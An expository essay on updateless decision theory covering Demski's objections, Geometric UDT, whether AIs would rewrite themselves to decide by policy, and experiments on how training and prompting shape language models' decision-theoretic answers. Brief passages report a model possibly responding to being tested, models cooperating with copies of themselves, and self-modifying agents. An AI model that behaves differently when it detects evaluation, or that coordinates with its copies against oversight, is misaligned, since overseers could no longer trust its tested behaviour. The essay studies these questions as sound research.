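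*How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that philosophers will soon find a better rule. Several arguments support the same norm for responding to evidence, but when the paper applies them to awareness growth, they support different norms, some of which seem too weak and others too strong. An open-minded agent therefore has to base its commitments on a probability that equally careful agents could set differently. Alice would act differently depending on whether she set that probability above or below 1/10.

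### When an opponent chooses what the agent discovers

A normal opponent can take advantage of Alice's open mind. Suppose it knows that she will settle on a p of 1/2 if crazy opponents ever occur to her. If it yields, she never thinks of them, and she gets 0. If it dares, she thinks of them and yields, and she gets −1. So it dares, imitating a crazy opponent to make her think of them.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable when an opponent does best by making it aware of something, and the agent then does worse against that opponent than it would have under its old policy. A closed-minded Alice is not exploitable, because a normal opponent knows that daring would lead to a crash. They also define a compromise agent, which keeps an open mind except where doing so would make it exploitable. In this game, the compromise agent acts the same as a closed-minded one. Alice always dares,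 which is worth −5 instead of −1 by her revised prior.

She cannot protect herself against both opponents because, when she has to choose, each has just dared and she cannot tell which one she faces. Deterring the normal one requires being an agent that dares back, but she must yield to survive the crazy one. If she could tell them apart and the normal one knew it, she would dare against the normal one and yield to the crazy one, for an expected payoff of −p.

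Macé and colleagues prefer the open-minded agent that is best by its revised prior, even though it is sometimes exploitable. They argue, reasonably, that if Alice had known about crazy opponents all along and thought them this common, she would have chosen to yield, and normal opponents would have dared against her then too. Exploitation therefore leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have. But this defence doesn't address opponents who behave outrageously so that others will take outrageous behaviour into account. If enough agents are open-minded in this way, each can gain by behaving outrageously first, which creates a new form of commitment race.

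If Alice's starting beliefs are wrong, ignorance can help her again. Suppose that only one opponent in twenty is actually crazy, but that Alice would put p at 1/2 if she thought of crazy opponents. Until they occur to her, she always dares, which has an expected payoff of −0.5 at the true frequencies. Once they do, she yields and gets −1. Someone who knew the frequencies but couldn't pass them on would therefore make her 0.5 better off by keeping her from thinking of crazy opponents, and by making sure that an opponent's daring didn't raise the idea either.

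Alice can't do this for herself, because she would have to think of crazy opponents to decide against thinking of them. She might still distrust new ideas in general. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that knows there are things it has not conceived of. The agent estimates how likely it is to encounter evidence it can't explain and how valuable that would be, even though it can't describe what it would learn. If its opponents choose what it encounters, it could well assign such discoveries a negative value.

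Closing its mind in advance would protect the agent without requiring it to avoid information. Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would want this only if keeping an open mind took more computation, if the agent feared acquiring beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse, or if others treated closed-minded agents better. Others might do so because a fixed policy is easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment. But a closed-minded agent crashes with every crazy opponent, and Alice can't take those crashes into account when she commits if she has never thought of such opponents. She could set aside some probability at the start for "something I haven't thought of", which might make her slower to commit but wouldn't settle which prior to use once that something turned up.

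### Paying every week for the same coin

Demski's objections concern possibilities that are in the prior and stay there too long. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski (2024) imagines a counterfactual mugging that never ends. The predictor asks for $100, and the agent pays. The predictor then returns every week to ask again, based on the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000 for each week it predicted the agent would pay.

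Under the prior, each payment is worth $4,950 every week, as in Nesov's original version, so an agent following UDT pays for as long as the predictor keeps asking. By the hundredth week, the agent has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world it learned in the first week does not exist. Demski expects many people to lose patience at some point, and sooner if a digit of pi replaces the coin.

Several readers were untroubled. One said the weekly demands amount to a single mugging with a recurring payment. That seems right, because repetition gives no new reason to refuse if someone accepts that a bet is worth $4,950 and can afford to lose it repeatedly. Demski later agreed that the story conveys his intuition only to people who already share it, and said his other example was more persuasive.

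### Lizard World

In that example, the agent's prior assigns equal probability to living on Earth and living in Lizard World, where the lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and richly reward any agent whose policy is updateful. The agent can see that it lives on Earth, but the lizards' reward depends on its whole policy, including what it would do on Earth. An agent following UDT therefore refuses to pay in a counterfactual mugging on Earth as long as the lizards offer more than the mugging is worth.

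Lizard World can be much less probable and still favor refusing if its reward is larger. Suppose its probability is one in a thousand, the lizards pay 1,000,000 for refusing, and a policy of paying the predictor is worth 450 on Earth, as before. Under the prior, refusing is worth 1,000 and paying only about 450. An opposite predictor could reverse the recommendation in the original mugging in the same way. Lizard World adds a problem about learning. Agents need broad priors to learn what sort of world they are in, but a broad prior, such as one that gives some probability to every world a computer program could generate, is likely to include many worlds like Lizard World.

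One reader replied that updateful agents have the same problem. An agent might think it likely that a god who never intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski answers that an updateful agent has more ways to recover. Evidence can lower the probability it assigns to the god, a preference for simple hypotheses can make that probability start low, and its designers can correct its estimates directly. An updateless agent on Earth has overwhelming evidence against Lizard World, but it still uses the prior probability when it chooses.

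Another reader suggested that the lizards might be balanced by anti-lizards, who reward the opposite behaviour. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, though he doubts that everything cancels. With a reward of 1,000,000 and a mugging worth 450, the anti-lizards would solve the problem only if the prior probability of the lizards exceeded theirs by no more than about 0.045 percentage points. Nothing guarantees this, and larger rewards would make the allowed difference smaller.

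A defender of UDT can also answer that the agent departs from the best behaviour on Earth only when it has a good reason. Demski responds that a reason found in the prior is good only if the prior deserves trust. Philosophers stipulate in their decision problems that the coin is fair and that nothing else matters, which makes the agent's prior correct by construction, but a real agent has to get its prior without that guarantee.

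### Letting the prior catch up

Demski offers two conditions that would make an updateless agent learn. Under one of them, Eventual Learning, the agent always acts on a policy that is best by some earlier set of its beliefs, but that set moves forward without limit as time passes. Suppose those beliefs are always a year old. The agent pays the weekly predictor $5,200 over a year and stops when the beliefs it uses include the result of the toss. By the original prior, this is worth 52 × $4,950 = $257,400, which is much less than paying forever but far more than refusing. The agent would stop considering Lizard World a year after it saw that it was on Earth.

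The lag also limits how long policy selection protects the agent. An agent that learns something harmful today can act for a year as if it didn't know, but after that the knowledge affects its choices. If it expects to meet a predictor in two years, it again has a reason not to look at the coin.

The other condition, Learning-UDT, restricts the agent's prior without changing how it chooses. The original prior and every later set of beliefs must eventually recommend the same acts. This rules out both the endless mugging and a Lizard World whose rewards matter forever. Demski does not know whether any prior can meet this condition and still be broad enough to learn from. He also objects that an agent that excludes such worlds from its prior is deceiving itself unless they really are impossible. He concedes, at least for the moment, that they are possible, and he does not insist that rationality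 requires Eventual Learning.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a learning-theoretic approach to AI alignment, concluded more bluntly in a December 2025 review of the essay that an agent cannot both be perfectly updateless and learn. Learning eventually requires moving to something like updated beliefs, but an updateless agent cares forever about worlds that turned out not to exist. Her own position is close to the earlier suggestion that agents should update on calculations but not on observations. That would solve the problem of a weekly mugging over a digit of pi, but not that of a mugging over a coin or of Lizard World.

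### Puppies and rainbows

The conflict with learning matters most when the agent has to learn what its goal should be. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) considers a superintelligent AI whose designers know that humans value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds. Within three seconds of starting up, the AI will observe enough about humans to know which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, since puppies are harder to make. Filling it with the wrong one is worth 0.

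In the simple version, each hypothesis about human values gives weight only to what happens if it is true. In the other version, the hypotheses are what Demski calls "nosy neighbours", which give just as much weight to what the AI would have done if they were false.

| AI's policy | Expected value, simple version | Expected value, nosy version |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
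| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what humans do not value | 0 | 95 |

In the simple version, a UDT agent makes whatever humans turn out to value. The best policy that ignores the observation is worth 50, so the information is worth 45.

In the nosy version, always making rainbows has an expected value of 100. There is a one-half chance that humans value rainbows, and in that case the policy scores 100 for the actual universe and another 100 for the universe the AI would have made if they had valued puppies. Making whatever humans value scores 100 in one case and 90 in the other, for an average of 95. So the AI makes rainbows even after observing with certainty that humans love puppies. The proof about informed policies still holds, since the information does no harm as judged by the prior, but the information has a value of exactly zero because the best policy ignores it.

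Demski argues that it can make sense to care about a universe that doesn't exist, because facts about it can show up in the real one. Someone might run a detailed simulation of it, and mathematics arguably contains a description of it even if no one does. People who think torture is wrong usually think it would also be wrong in a world whose inhabitants approved of it. One could program the AI to give nosy hypotheses zero probability, but Demski objects that human values may really be nosy.

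### Bargaining between hypotheses

His remedy is to treat the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. He had tried the idea in 2024 on a mugging that happens five times with the same coin. The agent starts with $500 and maximises the product of its final wealth if the coin lands heads and its final wealth if it lands tails.

| Payments of $100 | Final wealth if the coin landed badly | Final wealth if it landed well | Product, in millions |
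|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.2 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.1 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4.05 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. Ordinary UDT would pay all five times, because that gives the highest average.

Geometric UDT turns this into a general rule. It starts from the policy an updateful agent would follow, then looks for the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that starting point, without leaving any hypothesis worse off. In the nosy version, an updateful AI makes what humans value, so the puppy hypothesis starts at 90 and the rainbow hypothesis at 100. Always making rainbows would give them 0 and 200, which the rule excludes because the puppy hypothesis would lose. With these numbers, any policy that is better under one hypothesis is worse under the other, so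 the AI can keep making what humans value.

Trade becomes possible if each product is easier to make in the universe where humans value the other one. Suppose the AI could make 150 worth of rainbows in the universe where humans value puppies, and 135 worth of puppies in the one where they value rainbows. Swapping would raise the value under the puppy hypothesis from 90 to 135 and under the rainbow hypothesis from 100 to 150, so an AI using Geometric UDT would do it. Humans who love puppies would live among rainbows. They should be content with this if they care as much about puppies in a universe that doesn't exist as about puppies in their own, but this is a severe test of whether anybody does.

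A commenter noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number under the formula, so the rule has to exclude policies that leave any hypothesis worse off. Otherwise, making nothing at all, which is a loss of 90 for one hypothesis and 100 for the other, would score 9,000. Demski points out a more serious flaw. If one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another, any gain for one is a loss for the other. Every permitted policy then has a product of zero, so the rule scores a policy that helps all the remaining hypotheses the same as one that helps none. If the set is so broad that every hypothesis has an exact opposite, as Demski expects to be common with machine learning, no policy can improve on the starting point without making some hypothesis worse off. He suggests requiring agreement only from a coalition of hypotheses chosen to include human values with very high probability, but does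 not say how to choose it.

What counts as a hypothesis also affects whether knowledge can again hurt an agent following the rule. In the original counterfactual mugging, if "the coin is fair" is a single hypothesis, paying has an expected gain of 450, so the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying loses 100 under heads and gains nothing there, so the agent refuses. It then behaves like an updateful agent and loses an expected 450 by seeing the coin. Demski noticed in 2024 that the losing side of a mugging has no motive to bargain, and he supposed that it might agree as part of a larger deal. He also suggests weighting each hypothesis by its probability to make the division matter less, but that wouldn't give the heads hypothesis a reason to accept a loss.

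Some readers doubt that there was a problem to fix. One commenter argued that if what is valuable under each hypothesis doesn't depend on which universe is real, the AI has no reason to find out and should make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make. On this view, the example seems wrong only because people don't hold their values in this form. They want the AI to follow a good process for working out what matters, and an AI built to do that wouldn't average over hypotheses.

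Demski agrees that the AI should make rainbows if humans really want an even split between puppies and rainbows. If the split instead reflects ignorance about their true values, he thinks they should prefer a policy they know to be better by those values, whichever they are. Geometric UDT guarantees an improvement over an updateful AI, but not over always making rainbows. If the true values are rainbows, always making them is worth 200, while Geometric UDT is worth only 100. Compared with always making rainbows, Geometric UDT gives up 5 on average to ensure that humans who turn out to love puppies get 90 instead of nothing.

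## Would an advanced AI come to decide this way?

An AI could start out updateful and later rewrite itself to choose by policy, or competition and training could favour AIs that already choose this way. The case for rewriting is stronger, but the resulting agent would not quite match the one updateless decision theory describes.

### An agent that rewrites itself

Suppose an updateful agent can change its own code and expects to face many counterfactual muggings, each with a new coin. It will gain nothing from them if it leaves its code alone, but it expects to gain 450 from each if it turns itself into an agent that pays. CDT recommends the change because the new code will cause later predictors to forecast that the agent will pay, and EDT recommends it too. The agent doesn't have to believe that paying will be rational when the time comes, as long as it can foresee its own behaviour and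 change it.

The same reasoning applies to blackmailers, drivers in the desert and anyone else who might predict what the agent will do. The agent could prepare for all of them at once by changing how it decides, so that from then on it follows whatever policy looked best at the time of the change.

That moment becomes a permanent boundary for a CDT agent because the agent treats any forecast based on its old code as fixed, as it does in retro blackmail. Suppose a predictor copies the agent's code on Monday, the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, and the predictor tosses its coin on Wednesday. On Tuesday, the agent calculates that paying this predictor would lose 100 half the time and gain nothing, so it writes an exception into its new code. The new agent pays predictors who examine it after the change and refuses those who rely on older information. If 40% of the predictors it meets rely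 on older information, it averages 270 per mugging, while an agent that had been updateless from the start would average 450.

The boundary also affects how the agent treats its copies. It will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a copy made on Wednesday, since its choice of code on Tuesday determined what both would do, but it will betray a copy made on Monday. This could matter a great deal for a real AI, because by the time it can rewrite itself, its developers and perhaps its rivals will have studied it for months, and some may have kept copies.

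An EDT agent can treat its choice of new code as evidence about Monday's forecast, so it needs no exception for that predictor. But it has already updated on everything it saw before Tuesday. If it knows by then that a coin landed heads, it will refuse to pay for that coin even after rewriting itself. Self-modification therefore makes an agent updateless only about what it did not yet know, and its original decision theory still affects what it does.

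### Would an updateless agent stay as it is?

Supporters of UDT sometimes present it as the natural end of this process, because every other kind of agent has a reason to rewrite itself. An updateless agent arguably has no such reason, because it already follows the best policy by its own prior, and new code could not give it a better one by that prior. But this argument relies on the same conditions as the proof about informed policies, including computation that takes no time or resources, which no real agent has.

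A tiling theorem shows that agents of some kind would choose to build successors of the same kind. Demski writes in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* that he knows of no such theorem for UDT, so its stability is only a conjecture. He expects an updateless agent with a broad prior to modify itself, if only out of ignorance. He also points out that if he can see that UDT has trouble learning, other rational agents can too.

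In a dialogue in Demski's essay, an imaginary critic answers that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. The critic cites the philosopher Ben Levinstein, who showed that an agent that rates possible beliefs by how well they would guide its later decisions will generally rate its own highest. Take the earlier bet that wins 9 if an event happens and loses 11 if it does not. An agent that thinks the event 60% likely expects to gain 1 from the bet, so it would regard as a mistake any change of belief that made it decline.

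Demski replies that this result compares the agent's beliefs only with alternatives it can write out in full. Alice can think Bob's beliefs are better than hers because he has seen more, even if she doesn't know what they are. The critic is right that, in principle, she can treat Bob's beliefs as evidence once she learns them and does not need a new prior. But an updateless Alice would need a plan for every set of beliefs Bob might have. If his picture of the world is as large as hers, she may be unable to hold all the possibilities in mind. Adopting his beliefs could be much easier.

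The dialogue then turns to an AI whose designers know exactly what humans value but not which prior to give it. They want to use humanity's own prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates. The AI could work out which is right, but if it stayed updateless about this, it would act on a mixture of the two. If one candidate is bad enough, the result could be a catastrophe by the standards of the other. The designers should therefore want the AI to update on which prior is correct. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they should endorse. An AI with similar doubts would have reason not to commit to its present prior forever.

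### What competition favours

Soto doubts that most superintelligences will converge on one well-defined level of updatelessness, and he also doubts that this level will be high. He writes that neither claim looks very likely (above 80%), and his own view is that both are unlikely (below 50%). These are personal judgements rather than calculations from a model.

His main reason is that updatelessness comes in many degrees, and he sees no simple rule for deciding which facts an agent should update on. The answer depends on how the other agents think, and they may have different priors or have thought of things in a different order. More intelligence does not clearly help, because a superintelligence would know more game theory than humans but would also face opponents that are harder to understand. He accepts that superintelligences might find reliable rules of thumb about which discoveries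 are safe, and then have no trouble coordinating. He also thinks an AI's decision theory may depend largely on accidents of its training.

Competition could favour either updateful or updateless agents. Updateful agents give way to those who commit first, so they may lose most of their resources. Updateless agents resist this, but they stake everything on their prior. Soto compares them to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth. Suppose a bet doubles the stake with probability 60% and otherwise loses it. After ten bets, a gambler who stakes everything each time has about six times their starting money on average, but a 99.4% chance of being broke. One who stakes a fifth each time, as the Kelly rule recommends, averages only about one and a half times their starting money, but always has something left.

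The game of Chicken shows how the two pressures might balance. Suppose, with the payoffs used earlier, that a share c of drivers always dare, while the rest find out what the other driver has committed to and respond. Two responders both swerve and get 3 each. Drivers who always dare average 5 − 14c, and responders average 3 − 2c. Daring has the higher average payoff when fewer than one driver in six always dares, and the lower when more do, so selection would preserve a mixture. An updateless driver with a correct prior about c could choose well, but one with a wrong prior would keep choosing badly.

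### Decision theories in a simulated population

Topper tested the case for FDT in a simulation of 10,000 agents. At the start, a third of them follow FDT, a third follow CDT and a third always cooperate. The program pairs them at random for a prisoner's dilemma, 100 times in each generation. Two cooperators get 7 each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. After each generation, the program copies 1% of the agents, favouring high scorers, and removes 1%, favouring low scorers. It also changes the type of 0.1% at random.

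Before each game, each agent receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. CDT agents defect whatever the signal is, while FDT agents cooperate only if the other agent appears to follow FDT too. In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8, CDT agents 6.1 and unconditional cooperators 3.1. FDT then takes over the population.

FDT wins only if the signal is fairly reliable. At 60% accuracy or below, FDT agents never find it worthwhile to cooperate, so they behave and spread exactly as CDT agents do. FDT begins to win at about 65% accuracy. It also wins when CDT agents initially outnumber FDT agents by about nine to one, but only if random changes of type keep supplying new FDT agents. Without these changes, the ratio stays about the same.

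This experiment rewards agents for recognising that others who reason alike will act alike, which does not require updateless choice. Topper's other main experiment does test updateless choice. It uses two transparent boxes, one containing 1,000 and the other either 10,000 or nothing, and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. FDT agents, which leave the 1,000 behind when the other box is full, average 9,910, against 1,100 for CDT agents. Even if every agent starts with CDT, FDT dominates within 200 generations. Topper also ran the experiment six times with random payoffs and random predictor accuracies above 50%. FDT quickly took over in three of these runs, all with predictors that were right at least 68.9% of the time.

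But Topper's agents all know how accurate the predictor is, so the model leaves out the danger Soto describes. Suppose the FDT agents believed the accuracy was 99% when the predictor was really guessing. They would average 5,500 and the CDT agents 6,000, so selection would remove FDT. With these payoffs, only a large error would do this, since leaving the 1,000 is the better policy at any accuracy above about 53%. In the blackmail example, where the threshold was 91%, a much smaller error would make refusal the worse policy.

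### What training teaches

Reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat whatever has earned it reward, is a kind of selection too. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that a common family of these methods can only settle on "ratifiable" policies. A policy is ratifiable if an agent that others expect to follow it could not do better by acting differently. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 or nothing and the other box contains 1. Taking only the opaque box is not ratifiable, because an agent that the predictor expects to do so could get 11 by taking both. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an agent that learns to take both boxes averages 1.1, while one that takes only the opaque box averages 9.9.

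Aryal and colleagues built a learner that compares whole policies instead. It is infra-Bayesian, which means it can leave some probabilities open and choose the policy with the best worst-case expected value, as Iskandar's cautious agents do. The predictor reads the learner's policy, and the predictor's accuracy ranges from 50% to 100%. Taking one box is the better policy when that accuracy is above 55%, and the learner chose the better policy across the whole range.

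This result shows that such an agent can carry out policy selection, but it doesn't show that training leads to it. The programmers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the agent had nothing to learn. The box was also opaque, so an EDT agent would have taken one box too. The update rule is closer to updateless choice. When an observation rules out a branch, the agent keeps that branch's value as a fixed amount in later calculations, which helps its later choices agree with its original plan. But if the agent has a single ordinary prior, the rule reduces to conditionalization.

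Worst-case reasoning also makes an agent less dependent on its prior. In another experiment, the better of two options usually carried a small risk of losing 1,000. An ordinary Bayesian agent that initially gave this danger a 1% chance had a median shortfall of about 610 from the best policy, compared with about 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When the danger was in fact rare, the infra-Bayesian agent fell short by about 40, and a Bayesian agent with the right prior fell short by less than 1.

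Training can also change which theory a language model supports. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Two cooperators got 1 each and two defectors got nothing. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If 12 of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator scores about 0.47 and each defector scores 1.6. Training therefore strengthens defection, even though the model would do better if all its copies cooperated.

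After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On 130 questions about its views, 24 answers moved from EDT's side to CDT's and 2 moved the other way. Before training, it agreed in none of 20 attempts that cooperating with a copy was irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times. The researchers designed the training to produce this effect as efficiently as possible, and they think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models in quite this way. Other training could also reverse the effect. One reader thought even FDT should recommend defecting in this setup, which is plausible if the model's aim is to beat the group's average.

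Some other designs could lead towards EDT. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study idealised agents that predict their own acts along with everything else in the world. Such an agent treats its choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it can cooperate with a copy. However, it still updates on what it observes. It would therefore have the same reasons as an EDT agent to avoid looking at the coin, and to refuse to pay once it had seen the coin land heads.

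### What language models say

The questions put to Kimi come from DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's. According to Epoch AI, a research group, 407 of them have correct answers and test whether a model understands the theories. The other 130 ask what the model itself would recommend.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that models with a better understanding of decision theory agree more often with EDT. Both also increase when a model reasons for longer. But EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of these questions, so Anthropic looked at 102 answers in which Mythos 5 had worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT gave the same answer, and it always followed them. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT but not with EDT,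 and it followed FDT in ten. When the researchers who trained Kimi asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, each chose FDT all 100 times.

An informal survey from early 2026 points the same way. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* found that the leading models take one box in Newcomb's problem and choose to smoke in a problem where a gene makes people prone to both smoking and cancer, but smoking does not cause cancer. ("Thirder" refers to a view about an unrelated probability puzzle.) FDT recommends both of these choices. CDT recommends smoking but also taking both boxes, while EDT recommends taking one box but, on the usual account, not smoking.

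These answers show what the models endorse, but they are imperfect evidence even of that. One of the 12 cases in which Mythos 5 thought FDT and EDT disagreed was XOR blackmail, with the letter about a company scandal. The model refused to pay, but it recognised the problem, named the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares that it came from, and wrote that the expected answer was no. Anthropic acknowledges that the model may have been responding partly to being tested. CDT also refuses to pay in this case, so even a sincere refusal would not show that a model was updateless.

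Some of the questions are also poor measures of a model's views. In one from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant notices that its user's program will behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. "No" counts as the CDT answer, although someone who accepts EDT could easily think that no warning is necessary. Answers can also depend on wording. In one informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes by default, but took only one when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

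### What language models do

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma, instead of asking which decision theory they preferred. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each level. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected. Six models, including Kimi K2.6, went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating by a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but returned to always defecting as the score rose further.

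The models' written reasoning suggests that many cooperated out of self-interest. Some treated the score as the chance that the other player would match their choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With Topper's payoffs, this reasoning favours cooperation when the score is above 50%. But some models cooperated for much weaker reasons. Three did so when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. Some models also cooperated less when Kundu and colleagues described the score as a measure of difference.

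A model can cooperate with a similar player without being updateless, because it has not yet seen what the other player did. A direct test of updatelessness would be to show a model that the coin had landed heads and then ask it to hand over something it valued. The surrogate-goal experiments come closer to this, because the model is asked to take a threat to burn money as seriously as a threat against its user, even when it can see that the user would not be hurt.

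Before running other tests, Oesterheld and colleagues had to find out how the models normally responded to threats. Some seemed never to give in, which could look like an updateless policy of refusal. Even strong models, though, often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, about as readily as to real ones. A model's response to a threat is therefore weak evidence of how it reasons. The researchers also had to write more elaborate instructions to get varied and sensible behaviour before they could continue.

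Training and the three-step procedure both worked much better than instructions alone. The procedure, which keeps the model that responds ignorant of the nature of the threat, interfered least with the models' other behaviour. In 1,216 other situations where a model could stop money from burning, the procedure changed the model's choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for training. The models tested included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far less capable than those of late 2026, so newer models may find it easier to follow such a policy when told to.
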